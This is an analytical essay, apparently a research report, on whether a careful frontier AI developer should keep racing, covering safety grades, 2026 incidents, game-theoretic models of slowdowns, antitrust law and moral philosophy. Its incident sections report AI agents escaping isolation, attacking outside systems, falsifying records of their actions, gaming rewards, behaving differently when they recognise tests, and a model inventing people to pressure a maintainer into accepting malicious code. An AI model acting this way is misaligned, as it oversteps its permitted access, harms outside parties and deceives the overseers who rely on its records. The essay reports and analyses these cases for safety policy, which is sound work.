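OpenAI earned that score mostly because it had paused some of its work and described the steps it took. The low scores are harder to interpret because companies have a reason to keep their plans vague or private. ZURB mentions a lawyer's warning that a company that publishes a precise promise and then breaks it could face a claim of deceptive marketing.

A company's grade can also rise while its commitments get weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic a C+ for its safety framework. By the summer, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and its grade had risen to B−. The reviewers urged the company to restore the pledge, but they also credited the framework for being comparatively detailed and providing for outside audits.

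Actions that delay a company's work or cost it money are better evidence of care. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several. In February the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks models practise on, for about a month. Its staff flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI paused training after the July break-in and later shelved a model it had planned to release. At xAI, by contrast, the index's reviewers found no procedure that tied the decision to release a model to whether it had crossed a danger threshold.

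### Chinese developers and open weights

Government testers have checked some Chinese models directly, without relying on company documents. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI rated it about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop software exploits, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. It seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open models, so Chinese developers aren't all equally careless.

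Kimi K3, released a month later, also helped British and American testers with exploits and attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2. On the simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, while TechInformed gives GLM-5.2's average as step 11.

The fairest way to compare how careful two companies are is to look at what each does with a model of about the same ability. Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 have both completed that network at least once. Anthropic let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview, while Moonshot prepared to let anyone download Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the stronger model, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference in caution is large.

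How careful a developer is also matters because nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it, add filters or switch it off. In June the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Neither measure would work on a model whose weights are public. Each download is a complete copy that runs without contact with the developer, so it keeps working after the developer takes down the original. Users can run the model without the filters a company would add, and retrain it to stop refusing requests. If the developer publishes a safer version, anyone can keep using the old one.

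A Chinese company that took the lead might stop publishing weights, since a leading model would be more valuable to sell. How careful it was would then depend more on its own practices and its government's rules. The institute briefed its reviewers on Chinese law so that they wouldn't mistake a different system for negligence. The reviewers still described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

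### The leaders' own accidents

The companies with the best grades also had this year's most alarming accidents, which became known only after the index had stopped collecting evidence. Two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI would score their work, and many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks.

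The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, they had also falsified small parts of the record of their actions, which developers rely on to notice misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Caution about releases, which is much of what safety frameworks promise, would therefore not have prevented the incident.

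METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, and METR says nothing else important was removed except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting decisions.

Anthropic then searched its own records and on July 30 disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. A contractor had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had left them connected. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

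The UK AI Security Institute's July test is a rare comparison of models from two leading companies. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners, acted outside its task in nine of 43 runs (21%), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

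That difference between the two models is less certain than it looks. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. Most of Mythos 5's 17 actions were part of a single sustained effort. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' cyber filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible. Even so, the test doesn't support the idea that Anthropic's models are safer than OpenAI's.

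Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) accepts the count of nine runs in 43. In its August post, the company had blamed this summer's incidents on poor operational security, on motivated reasoning by its models, which may have explained away evidence that their targets were real, and on the models' recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal. The behaviour that UK AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* is harder to excuse, because the model often attacked in simulated scenarios where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

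Anthropic's next version, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of the company's simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. But UK AISI didn't get to test the model before its release. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI also disagree about whether newer models behave better because training improved them or because they have become better at recognising a test. If they are recognising tests, the lower figure could be very weak evidence of better behaviour outside them.

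Some employees share these doubts. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a warning that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." On November 24, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

None of this proves that the leaders are less careful than their followers. Leaders have more capable agents, run more tests and look harder for problems. A company that never searched its transcripts would have no incidents to disclose. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Meta had reported similar escapes, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. But the accidents are evidence against the stronger claim that a leader's care is enough to keep its models under control.

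### Whether care keeps up with capability

A company can improve its practices and still produce more dangerous models. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far and also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains how both can be true with the company's comparison to mountain guides, whose skill lets them take climbers to more dangerous places. The drop from 80% to 30% between two versions of Mythos is an improvement by a factor of about 2.7, so if the newer model could do three times as much damage when it misbehaved, the total danger would still have risen slightly.

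This counts against anyone who builds the most capable model, but it doesn't settle whether a replacement developer would be worse. The replacement would eventually build an equally capable model, so the answer depends on how it would behave then.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that care would still make a difference. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments in which models could cheat. In simulations based partly on this summer's incidents, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. It was also willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor the public models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly. So a developer that doesn't remove such environments may well get a more dangerous model. But the experiment is Anthropic's own and rather extreme,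 since even a careless company would mix sound environments with flawed ones.

The leading companies also differ in how they handle a model they consider dangerous, and Anthropic isn't always the more cautious one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. The same month, Anthropic said its most capable models required no pause as long as it followed its planned safeguards. At the time, it was using Mythos 5 and a stronger, unreleased "Model 2" heavily for its own work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Withholding Model 2 from customers doesn't remove the risk of using it internally, since OpenAI's break-in began with an internal model.

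### Which safety practices spread

The case for a careful leader also depends on a "race to the top", in which rivals copy the leader's practices. The table below lists four practices that spread to some extent.

| Practice | Who went first | Who followed | Other pressure | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, Meta and xAI in 2025 | International summits, then laws | Fuller frameworks, some without measurable thresholds |
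| Promising to pause at a danger threshold | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | International summits | All four weakened or dropped the promise |
| Limiting access to a model that is good at hacking | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, by July 2026 | Requests from the US government | OpenAI opened its model to the public on July 9 |
| Inviting outsiders to investigate an incident | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic announced plans in August | The accidents themselves | Too early to judge |

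Safety frameworks are the best evidence that Anthropic influences other developers, since it published one first and OpenAI followed within three months. But the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so OpenAI might have written something similar anyway. Companies later signed commitments at a summit in Seoul, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute links this year's fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. But laws don't guarantee that a company will be careful, as Mistral came last in the index despite being based in the European Union, which leads in regulating AI.

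Staff pressure has produced results that didn't last, such as Google's rule against building AI for weapons. Customers have sometimes pushed against caution, as when the Defense Department replaced Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI may have copied Anthropic's limits in a weaker form.

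The promises to pause are the clearest failure. The institute's reviewers said that the companies' retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Some companies, including OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, made their promises depend on what competitors do. The race to the top can also reverse, because a company that adopts a practice to match its rivals has less reason to keep it once they drop it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that this erosion began before governments had replaced the voluntary system with anything durable.

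After the July accidents, Anthropic unexpectedly followed OpenAI's example. It says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records, and both companies turned to METR. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt stricter isolation and real-time monitoring. It could do so because it controls access to those models, which is an advantage of being at the frontier. But OpenAI started these improvements because of an accident, and Anthropic's rivals could still learn from accidents if it left the field.

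A leader's influence on other developers has to reduce risk by more than the leader's added speed increases it. Suppose, as in the earlier three-developer example, that researchers halve the remaining risk every year. If a leader's example cut every developer's risk by a tenth, bringing dangerous AI forward by a little under two months would cancel that benefit. Nobody has measured how much a leader's example reduces risk or how much sooner a leader's work brings dangerous AI.

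The recent trend isn't encouraging. Between the winter and summer editions of the index, Anthropic and OpenAI rose from D to D+ on existential safety, and Google DeepMind stayed at D. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of tasks models can complete would have nearly quadrupled over those seven months.

### How large the gap is

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google seem to differ little in how careful they are, and the evidence doesn't reliably show which is the most careful. The index's reviewers preferred Anthropic, but Anthropic's model did worse than OpenAI's in the British test, and in August OpenAI was more cautious about a release. Google is harder to judge because little of this year's evidence outside the index concerns it.

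The gap between those three and either xAI or the Chinese developers is larger and more certain, particularly for safeguards on Chinese open models, which government testers examined themselves. It might still shrink if the followers took over. If Decker is right that a lead gives a company room to work on safety, a follower that gained the lead could do more of that work. Rivals could also hire a departing company's alignment researchers.

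These two gaps lead to very different results in the earlier example. The careful developer there had a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, and its exit had to delay the first dangerous system by about 13 months to break even. If its replacements had a 12% risk instead of the original mixture of 15% and 30%, about three months would be enough, which is close to the measured lag between the leading American companies. If all American developers stopped and developers with a 30% risk took over, the delay would have to be about 19 months, and most estimates put the American lead at six to nine months. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why the claim that replacements would be worse is much stronger for a country than for Anthropic alone.

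## Whether one developer's restraint leads others to slow down

When one AI developer slows down, its rivals might slow down too, and then even a modest step by one company could matter a good deal. People who argue that "someone else will build it" assume that the rivals will carry on or speed up. Two standard games from game theory show when to expect each response.

In both, two developers choose whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your rival's, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

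| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| You race | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

You do better by racing, whatever your rival does. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both race and get 2 each, although you would each have got 3 if you had both slowed down.

The other game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody wanders off after a hare:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
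|---|---|---|
| You slow | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| You race | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here you would rather slow down if your rival does, and race if it races. With these payoffs, slowing down is the better choice if you think your rival is more than 50% likely to slow down too.

If one developer publicly slows down first, its rival in the stag hunt gets 4 by slowing down and 3 by racing, so it slows down too. In the prisoner's dilemma, these payoffs are reversed, so the rival races.

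This can change if the developers face the same choice many times, because each can threaten to race from then on if the other ever does. With the payoffs above, that threat is enough to stop both from racing if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. The threat would stop working near the end of a race to superintelligence, because the winner might never face another round.

### Telling the two games apart

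The games differ in whether a developer would still want to race if it knew its rival had slowed down. That depends partly on how dangerous it thinks racing is and how much it wants to avoid a catastrophe.

Grace's payoffs from earlier illustrate this. RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), recalls that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at 15–25%. At that level of risk, if a developer's loss from a disaster is ten times the cost of building the AI, racing alone is worthwhile and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is a hundred times that cost, racing alone isn't worthwhile and the game is a stag hunt. So two companies that agree about the risk can still be in different positions if one cares more about winning.

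Asking the companies doesn't settle whether one developer's restraint would lead others to slow down. In both games, a company does better if its rival slows down, so even a company that intends to race has a reason to praise slowing down. Actions that such a company would be unlikely to take are better evidence.

Rivals can learn much more from a costly delay than from a public endorsement of slowing down. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a rival would match a real slowdown. If 95% of the companies that would match it publicly endorse slowing down, and 80% of the other companies do too, an endorsement should raise your estimate only to 34%. But suppose that half of the companies that would match a slowdown, and only a tenth of the others, would delay a training run without an accident forcing them to. Seeing such a delay should raise your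 estimate from 30% to 68%, which is enough to make slowing down worthwhile in the stag hunt.

Even a company that accepts a costly delay may not be imitating another. Two companies can slow down in the same month because one copied the other, or because both were worried about the same accident or the same politicians. Imitation is more likely if the second company had no accident of its own and adopted a specific measure the first had already taken.

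These were the main steps in 2026:

| Date | Step | Cost to the company | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Very little | OpenAI's break-in |
| Late July | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Training time | OpenAI's break-in |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for pacing; Musk, Altman and Hassabis agree | Little, apart from Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators | Earlier talks between companies; coming elections |
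| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again | Training time | A second escape |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces a delay to pretraining and a 14-day wait | At least six weeks, and staff moved to safety | Criticism and political pressure |
| November 30 | Altman and Brockman call for limits on superintelligence | Very little | Political pressure |

### From the July statement to September

The employees' statement showed that people at rival companies shared a worry. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signers. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, but they didn't yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said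 they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

Signing required little of them, but it may still have helped. In a stag hunt, a company that would like to slow down may race only because it doubts that its rivals want to slow down too. The signatures gave each company a little more reason to believe that they do.

OpenAI gave up more when it paused training that summer. In *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) reports that OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Meanwhile, investors were complaining that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's.

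But OpenAI was responding to its own problems rather than copying another developer. It had just discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it was also worried about the hacking ability of its Astra model. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) adds that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate. Liu mentions a suspicion that companies might use safety pauses to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company was doing this.

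When OpenAI paused some training, Anthropic didn't do the same. In August it said that its most capable models required no pause. But in his September essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. If Anthropic had fully done so, it would presumably have paused some training too.

Amodei published that essay at 10 a.m. on September 12. Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct. Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

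The speed is less impressive than it looks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed three days later that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Altman and Hassabis may therefore have known roughly what Amodei was going to propose. Altman also announced that day that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026, a potentially costly decision. But he had said so in an interview recorded on the Friday, before Amodei's essay came out.

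Within a week, Anthropic was considering a new release to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to three people cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). OpenAI had released Astra on September 3, and it already had about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the expense company Ramp, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable.

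A company can release a finished model and still train the next one more slowly, and one of the sources said Anthropic was still evaluating the model's safety. But a company that releases a model in response to a rival's release, as Anthropic may have done that autumn, is behaving as the prisoner's dilemma predicts.

OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models a second time. On September 20, one of its agents, which was supposed to have no internet access, found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "all inference for our most capable models" had stopped while the company strengthened its systems. This was a sacrifice because nobody could run those models in the meantime.

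It came less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, but the essay probably had little to do with it. OpenAI had responded to its July accident in much the same way, before Amodei called for pacing. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few days later, but it did so because the model had fallen short in alignment tests.

### Embedded evaluators

The most concrete promise in Amodei's September essay was about embedded evaluators, outsiders he wants working inside each AI company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

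Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This doesn't itself slow training, but it could make a later slowdown believable. In a stag hunt, a company slows down only if it thinks its rival has too, and training is easy to hide. An evaluator could confirm that a training run hadn't started, or notice that the company had moved its chips to other capability research.

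That helps only if rivals trust the evaluators. METR is an obvious candidate, but Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that sceptics point to its financial and personal ties with Anthropic. Safety groups often employ former employees of the leading companies, and some accept free use of their models. OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to stop a training run on the word of people it considers close to Anthropic. Both companies might more easily accept two evaluators, one chosen by each.

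By November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps across the industry. If OpenAI or Google now admits evaluators, it may be following Anthropic's example or doing what the government wants. Anthropic's example could also have influenced the accord, in which case its restraint would have reached other developers through the government.

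### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 18, four consumers filed a class action in California, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

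According to Stan, the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They rely on press reports and the executives' public statements, and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the endorsements as the acceptance.

The plaintiffs also cite the executives' statements about antitrust law. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or for legislation. The plaintiffs take the first statement as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the second as evidence that they intended to coordinate anyway. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

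These are only allegations, and praising an essay is very different from agreeing to stop training on a particular date. But the case illustrates that companies in a stag hunt need to reassure each other that they will slow down, and a court might see such reassurances between competitors as an agreement.

A company that decides on its own to delay a training run has made no agreement, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act shouldn't apply. A rival might then see the delay and decide that it can wait too. American courts generally require more than similar behaviour before they infer an agreement, so companies should be able to follow each other's example as long as each decides for itself.

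That protection weakens if developers discuss the delay beforehand or if one promises to continue it only if a named rival joins. Irving's trial pause, in which a company publicly invites others to follow, could therefore carry some legal risk. The company could reduce the risk by announcing its own safety standard and leaving its rivals to respond. Even then, the plaintiffs could try to portray Anthropic's November delay as part of the agreement they allege.

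An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes what companies might do if the law allowed it. A developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work, and other developers would be told the result and pause related work too. They would all resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In the version closest to current law, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. A binding agreement between companies would probably need a legal exemption, but a law requiring all of them to slow down would make an agreement unnecessary.

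Some critics oppose an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one "a ruse". Companies could also use safety meetings to divide up customers or agree not to cut prices, so any exemption would have to be narrow.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is the best evidence this year that a leading company will slow down without an accident forcing it to. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and it is about 40% of the usual lag between the leading American companies. Anthropic also said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

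Moving staff may be an even better sign. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security and related work, and the more than 100 it is now moving include several senior leaders. A company can quietly make up for a late start by working faster, but that's harder without some of its most experienced people. The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice, and Häggström considers it far too short.

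The delay may still have slowed Anthropic less than Amodei suggests. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone at the company would probably blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. The embedded evaluators could help settle this if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

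METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability arrives, not when a training run starts. By that standard, Anthropic has barely slowed down if Lifland's estimate of two or three days is right.

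Investors don't seem to have minded the delay, as Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it was announced. The rise had other possible causes, including weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption. By contrast, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes a scenario in which the company loses perhaps $2 billion of its value a day by halting a more advanced model. If investors did like the delay, it was less of a sacrifice, but other companies also have less to fear from copying it.

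Anthropic may have been following OpenAI. RogerDearnaley pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems in the autumn. If so, Anthropic could wait six weeks without falling behind its main rival, which is when a company in a stag hunt would be willing to slow down. OpenAI's pauses would then have led Anthropic to pause a few months later, even though OpenAI hadn't meant to set an example.

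But Anthropic was also under pressure. When its shares began trading on November 19, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic wasn't a safe AI lab, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. Amodei said only that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. Any of these could have contributed, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

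Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* hours after Amodei's. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety measures grows, and that companies would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

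OpenAI did not match the delay. Its latest known training pause dated from September and followed an accident. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that Altman and Brockman probably hadn't written their whole essay in a few hours, and that it came out on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release.

They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than have humans lose control over the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Taken literally, this commitment contradicts the "someone else will build it" argument, because OpenAI would refuse to build an uncontrollable system even if a rival were about to build one. But OpenAI won't have to show whether it means this until it is much closer to being able to build such a system.

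### Regulatory capture and China

David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, thought the September endorsements might be a trick. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. Regulatory capture means companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for example by making it hard for smaller rivals to catch up.

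The suspicion is reasonable. As Olson explains, Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei may be sincere but objects to letting the leading company decide how the industry should regulate itself.

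Sacks's test is a good one because a slowdown imposed on everyone can protect a leader, while a leader that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up. Anthropic partly passed it in November by delaying its own model without requiring its rivals to do anything. It announced the delay almost four weeks after the midterm elections, so this wasn't an election-season stunt. OpenAI's pauses count for less because accidents prompted them.

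Anthropic could still be trying to shape the law. Amodei announced the delay in the same essay that outlined his proposed legislation, and a company that has already slowed down is more persuasive when it asks Congress to make all developers slow down. But if Anthropic is seeking influence, it is accepting a delay to get it, and critics can judge the proposed law by whether it would burden small companies that pose little danger.

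China is a bigger obstacle to a wider slowdown. In September, Berkowitz found nobody there who had similarly changed their mind, and the two companies that followed the July statement with actual delays were American. If American companies slowed down for longer, their customers could also switch to Chinese open models, which some American businesses already use because they are cheap.

Chinese developers haven't slowed down in response, but that isn't strong evidence that restraint can't spread to China. So far, American companies have slowed down by weeks, and Chinese developers are still months behind. They may have seen little slowdown to match, and would probably want to catch up before considering one. Still, 2026 doesn't yet provide evidence that American restraint leads China to slow down.

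### What would show that restraint spreads

The clearest sign that one developer's restraint leads others to slow down would be a rival delaying a major training run in the next few months with no recent accident of its own. The evidence would be stronger if the rival copied a specific measure, such as the 14-day wait, and let outsiders confirm that it hadn't moved its chips to other capability work. A delay at Google would therefore be better evidence than a third pause at OpenAI after a third escape.

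If OpenAI or Google instead brought a training run forward, or rushed out a model to win over Anthropic's customers during the delay, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma. If a rival releases a better model in January and Anthropic still extends its delay because its safety work isn't finished, it will be hard to argue that competition alone sets Anthropic's pace.

One company's restraint is unlikely to slow its rivals immediately, because training runs take months to plan and a rival may already have committed its chips. Rivals' plans from before November 30 would show whether a later delay was a change or was already scheduled. Embedded evaluators with access to those plans could check this without publishing them.

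There may not be much time to find out whether other companies will follow Anthropic voluntarily. The new Congress meets in January, and Lotz (2026) reports growing calls for restrictions on AI development in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. If Congress imposes a waiting period on every company, they may all slow down, but it will be much harder to tell whether any of them would have done so by choice.

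## Whether it matters morally that someone else would do it

Even if rivals would ignore a company's restraint and soon build the same dangerous system, it isn't obvious that the company is morally permitted to build it first. Philosophers have argued about this for half a century, often using weapons research as an example.

A company in this position could be offering an excuse, that it does no wrong because the harm would happen anyway. Or it could be giving a positive reason, that it should do the work because it would do it better than whoever took its place. Anyone who relies on the positive reason must also explain how far a person may take part in a wrong to reduce it.

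### The weapons scientist and the bean thieves

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Jonathan Glover (1975) imagined a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country shouldn't do this research but points out, correctly, that someone else would take the job. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. The argument seems to excuse far too much, even working as a hired killer, since somebody will always be willing to do it. Yet Glover thought it was very hard to refute, especially for consequentialists like himself, who judge acts by their consequences.

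Glover distinguishes between an act that makes no difference and one that makes only a tiny difference. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but every plate is empty. Glover answers that, by what he calls the principle of divisibility, each bandit did a hundredth of the total harm, equivalent to taking one villager's lunch.

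If a bandit in this example stayed home, nobody would take his place, and every plate would have one more bean. The principle therefore defeats an AI company's claim that its share of the danger is too small to count, but not the claim that a rival would supply whatever the company withheld.

Glover replies to that claim by pointing to the side effects of taking or refusing the job. A scientist who refuses a weapons research job can look for more useful research. Refusing on principle also makes weapons work a little less respectable, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without seeming a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job and secretly works slowly would have to deceive colleagues constantly, and that habit might spread beyond work.

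Glover admits that side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. He imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, who might be justified in accepting the job. So he still allows the excuse for someone whose refusal would change nothing, including what other people think. A frontier developer is hardly ever in that position, since the closure of a leading AI company would be widely reported.

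A common reply to the excuse that someone else would do it is "What if everyone did that?", and Buterin's appeal to the Golden Rule is similar. Glover finds the question unhelpful because the answer depends on how you describe the act. It would be terrible if every scientist made chemical weapons, but much less would change if scientists made them only when someone equally qualified would otherwise do so. If the description leaves out what others will do, following this test can lead to disaster, such as disarming alone next to an enemy that then attacks.

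### The chemist and the explorer

In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate. George has poor health and can't easily find work, and his wife's job is putting a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, someone far more zealous will take the post and advance the weapons further.

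George therefore has the positive reason as well as the excuse, since his family would gain and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks George still has a strong reason to refuse, because people build their lives around commitments and lose their integrity if they give them up whenever the total consequences favour it.

Williams also describes Jim, who arrives in a South American town as soldiers prepare to shoot 20 captives. If Jim shoots one of them, the soldiers will free the other 19. Here Williams thinks utilitarians are probably right that Jim should shoot, but objects that they reach the answer too easily.

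Jim's situation differs in three ways from that of a company that wants to justify building AI by saying it does so more safely than others. Jim knows what the soldiers will do, whereas the company can only predict what its rivals will do. The company can also negotiate with its rivals, while Jim has no third option. And by leading the field, the company helps its rivals go faster, but Jim doesn't make the soldiers any deadlier.

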